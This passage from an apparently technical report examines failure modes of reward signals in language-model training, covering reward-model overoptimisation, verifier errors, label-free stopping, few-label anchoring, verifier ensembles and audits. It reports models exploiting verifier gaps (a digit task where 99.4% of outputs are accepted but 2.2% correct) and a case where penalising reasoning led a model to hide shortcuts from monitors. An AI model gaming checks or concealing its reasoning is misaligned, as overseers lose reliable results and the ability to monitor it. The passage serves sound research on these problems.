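An external reward has its own failures. The standard experiment on reward models is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised outputs against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score typically rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they described the true gain with

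d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Beyond that point, by this formula, the output is worse than if nobody had optimised it.

The smaller reward model is most accurate on outputs similar to its training data. A search for the highest score also finds outputs that the model scores too highly, and a more intensive search selects more of them. The same effect inflates scores in repeated self-refinement.

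### Errors in a verifier

Verifiers make fewer mistakes than reward models, but training can exploit the ones they make. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises whenever

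p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all responses are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but 60% of the accepted responses are now wrong, only 32% of all responses are correct, even though the average reward has risen by 30 points.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong can grow because each accepted error contributes to the update just as a correct response does, so training reinforces errors more strongly the more common they are. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple decision problem, correctness improved along with the reward when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50%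 were. The outcome of majority-vote training similarly depends on which answer is ahead at the start.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed this task to invite cheating, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training. Moya and colleagues also cite a less artificial 2026 experiment by Helff and colleagues, in which models that were supposed to infer a general rule from examples often listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted this.

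Their most general result is that a developer cannot always tell from the training record, however detailed, whether every accepted response was correct. The verifier can give the same verdicts when all the accepted responses are correct and when some are wrong. Training then proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record in both cases, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart.

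This is a worst-case result because it assumes no other knowledge about what is correct. A person who checks the digit task's responses against the rules will notice the errors at once, but that person is adding information. The same argument applies to a majority vote, although Moya and colleagues do not discuss it. The model's samples, votes and level of agreement would be the same whether or not the winning answer was right.

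### The failures side by side

| Score | What can raise it without better answers | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Features it overrates, such as length | New human judgements |
| Test suite | Programs that fail only on cases the tests omit | More tests |
| Majority vote | Giving the same wrong answer every time | Known answers |
| Token confidence | Repetition or very short answers | Looking at the outputs |
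| Self-judgement | Phrases that make the judge say yes, or a more lenient judge | Known answers or an independent check |

Self-generated signals avoid the flaws specific to an outside scorer. They contain no annotators' mistakes beyond those the model has already absorbed, and they give the model no incomplete test suite to exploit. In the earlier experiment on guessing bloggers' gender, for example, a model trained on labels chosen for coherence did better than one trained on labels from people, who were often wrong.

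A self-generated reward has the drawback of changing with the model. A developer who finds a gap in a test suite can add a test, and the repair lasts. A majority vote can't be repaired this way because its errors are the model's own. An external scorer can also make errors unrelated to the model's, in which case the scorer and the model can correct each other.

### Stopping without labels

A developer can use labelled questions to stop training when accuracy peaks. The self-generated reward does not show when this happens, because it keeps rising during collapse.

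He and colleagues' Model Collapse Step appears to offer a way round this. They train a model on majority-vote rewards and record the step at which "reward accuracy" drops below 1%. Models that take longer to reach this point also gain more from later training on true answers. For seven models, the short runs needed about 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers. He and colleagues list the method as requiring no true answers.

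Their own definition of reward accuracy contradicts this. It is the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward equals the true reward. Computing the true reward requires an answer key, so detecting the collapse needs labels even though the training is label-free.

The threshold is also reached too late to serve as a stopping rule. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only when more than 99% of responses receive the wrong reward, and by then the model has failed almost completely. He et al. designed the measure for choosing a model to train, where a late signal does no harm. A small labelled sample might be enough for that purpose, since it takes few labels to recognise near-total failure.

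A label-free version would have to track something else, most obviously the step at which agreement approaches 100%. He and colleagues compared Qwen models and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions reached full agreement by about step 180, while the versions specialised in mathematics or trained on worked solutions stayed between 30% and 60% and were more stable. This suggests the measure might rank models in a similar order, but He and colleagues did not test whether it predicts later gains. Full agreement is also not always a bad sign, since their runs on 32 problems reached it quickly and stayed accurate.

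Other quantities that need no labels have similar limits:

- **Response length and repetition** can expose the collapses caused by likelihood and entropy rewards, but not a gradual shift towards well-written wrong answers.
- **The flip rate** of majority answers falls when they settle, whether they are right or wrong.
- **Entropy** gives conflicting advice. Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, and found that the mixtures with higher initial entropy generally improved more. He and colleagues found that base models with higher entropy collapsed sooner than versions trained on worked solutions. Both can be true, because a model with much to gain from better formatting may also be the first to fail afterwards.

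Even with labels, the right moment to stop training depends on what the developer measures. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reduce its token entropy. By update 80, its MATH500 score had risen from 59.1% to 78.8%, while its score on the harder AIME 2025 problems had fallen from 50.0% to 30.8%. A developer who watched only MATH500 would have had no reason to stop. Judging by the percentages, though, the AIME drop is only about five questions, so it could partly be chance.

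A small number of labels can do this job. With 100 labelled questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so a fall of 15 points would usually be visible. The labels need not enter the reward. A search that uses them only to decide when to stop is still mostly self-guided, although its reported gain depends on outside information.

### A few true labels

The other compromises add some outside information to the reward itself. To remedy collapse, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answers to some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

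Surprisingly few labels are enough, and the logarithm in the reward may help explain why. On an unlabelled problem, a persuasive phrase might raise the judge's probability of answering "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. On a labelled problem, the judge might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.001 and a right one 0.99, a difference of 6.9 in reward. Rentschler and Roberts did not rescale the rewards for each question, so one labelled problem could have as much influence as dozens of unlabelled ones. They did not test this explanation, but they suggest more generally that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness.

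Moya and colleagues instead use audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted response is correct. Making the audited errors less likely can also make similar correct responses less likely. Their method therefore removes any part of this correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so if the overall rate stays the same, any decrease in the probability of wrong accepted responses is matched by an equal increase in the probability of correct ones.

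On the digit task, this raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when every accepted response was audited, and to 95.2% when each had a 25% chance of being audited. The proof behind the method assumes that audits cover all the errors, so it doesn't guarantee the second result. Auditing a quarter of all accepted responses is still a lot compared with providing answers to 1% of the problems, but the tasks are too different to show which approach uses human effort better.

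### Combining weak verifiers

Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 imperfect reward models and judge models, giving more weight to the accurate ones. A plain average of their scores does badly because their accuracies differ by up to 37.5 percentage points.

Estimating those accuracies would normally take many labels. Weaver estimates most of what it needs from how often the verifiers agree. Let w be the share of responses that are correct, and let di be how much more often verifier i accepts correct responses than wrong ones. If two verifiers make their errors independently, given whether the response is correct, then

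covariance of their verdicts = w × (1 − w) × di × dj.

With three or more verifiers, these equations determine the magnitude of each d. Suppose half the responses are correct and every pair among three verifiers has a covariance of 0.04. Each d then has a magnitude of 0.4, so each verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses differ by 40 percentage points. Determining the sign requires a further assumption, such as that most verifiers are better than chance, because verifiers that all preferred wrong answers would produce the same covariances.

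Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate w. It chose the right response 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for perfect selection. Most of the outside information comes from the verifiers' training, which included human preferences, so the small number of new labels understates the total supervision. Verifiers that make the same mistakes also seem more reliable than they are.

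The full method uses about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10^18 arithmetic operations) per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and reduced the compute to about 1 exaFLOP per question, apparently including generating the responses. After that one-time training, checking the responses adds less than 1% to the compute needed to generate them.

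### Costly checks for the best candidates

Sometimes an accurate check exists but is too expensive to run on every candidate. A search can then use a cheap score to decide which candidates deserve the check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best policy when the chance of passing is known for every score. The policy checks a candidate if its chance of passing exceeds a threshold t, which satisfies

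cost of a check × average of max(chance of passing − t, 0) = t × cost of a sample.

The expected total cost is the cost of a check divided by t. For example, suppose a sample costs 1 and a check costs 10, and that 10% of candidates score high and pass half the time, while the rest pass 1% of the time. The threshold t is then 0.25, so the search checks only the high-scoring candidates, at an expected total cost of 40. Checking every candidate would cost about 186.

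In practice these chances are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues' method starts with a few samples and checks, and increases both until a candidate passes. In tests on competition mathematics and programming, with trained reward models providing the low-compute score, the method found a correct answer to every solvable problem. A search with the same average compute but a fixed number of samples and checks succeeded in 74.4% of trials in mathematics and 88.0% in programming.

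The perfect success rate is partly a result of the design, because the method stops only when a check succeeds and the tests excluded problems with no correct answer among the samples (33 of the 60 in mathematics). The resource savings are more informative. A fixed search that also solved every problem used 2.9 times the resources in mathematics and 5.5 times in programming.

A self-generated score could replace the reward model, because the method uses only the order of the scores. The guarantee requires that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Agreement or likelihood may satisfy this on some tasks, but in earlier experiments some models' confidence predicted error once they reasoned at length. Dughmi and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, any search can cost more than the informed optimum by a factor that grows as checks become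 more expensive relative to samples. A bad score therefore wastes money, but it cannot make the search accept a wrong answer if the final check is sound.

### Where people can correct a model

An external reward also lets people intervene in training. They can inspect an answer key, dispute a grading rule, add a missing test or collect new judgements, and the next round of training will reflect the change. In a reward-free search, people still choose the starting model, the prompts and the questions, but no step of the search checks the result against their judgement. If the starting model has a bias that its samples share, the search strengthens that bias without any human decision that someone could later reverse.

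Interventions in the reward can also go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

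The penalty came from outside the model, so this was a failure of an external reward. The penalty made the model's reasoning less useful for monitoring what the model was doing. Self-judgement could have the same effect if the judge reads the reasoning and rewards whatever looks honest or careful, as the judge in Rentschler and Roberts' experiments might. Showing the judge only the final answer, as in the Countdown puzzles, at least removes the direct pressure on the reasoning.

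Audits suit this purpose better than a permanent penalty because people can examine a random sample of outputs without rewarding the model for how its reasoning reads. With an external reward, people already do some of this checking when they write labels or repair tests. Without one, developers have to schedule the checks, since rising agreement won't prompt anyone to look at the outputs.
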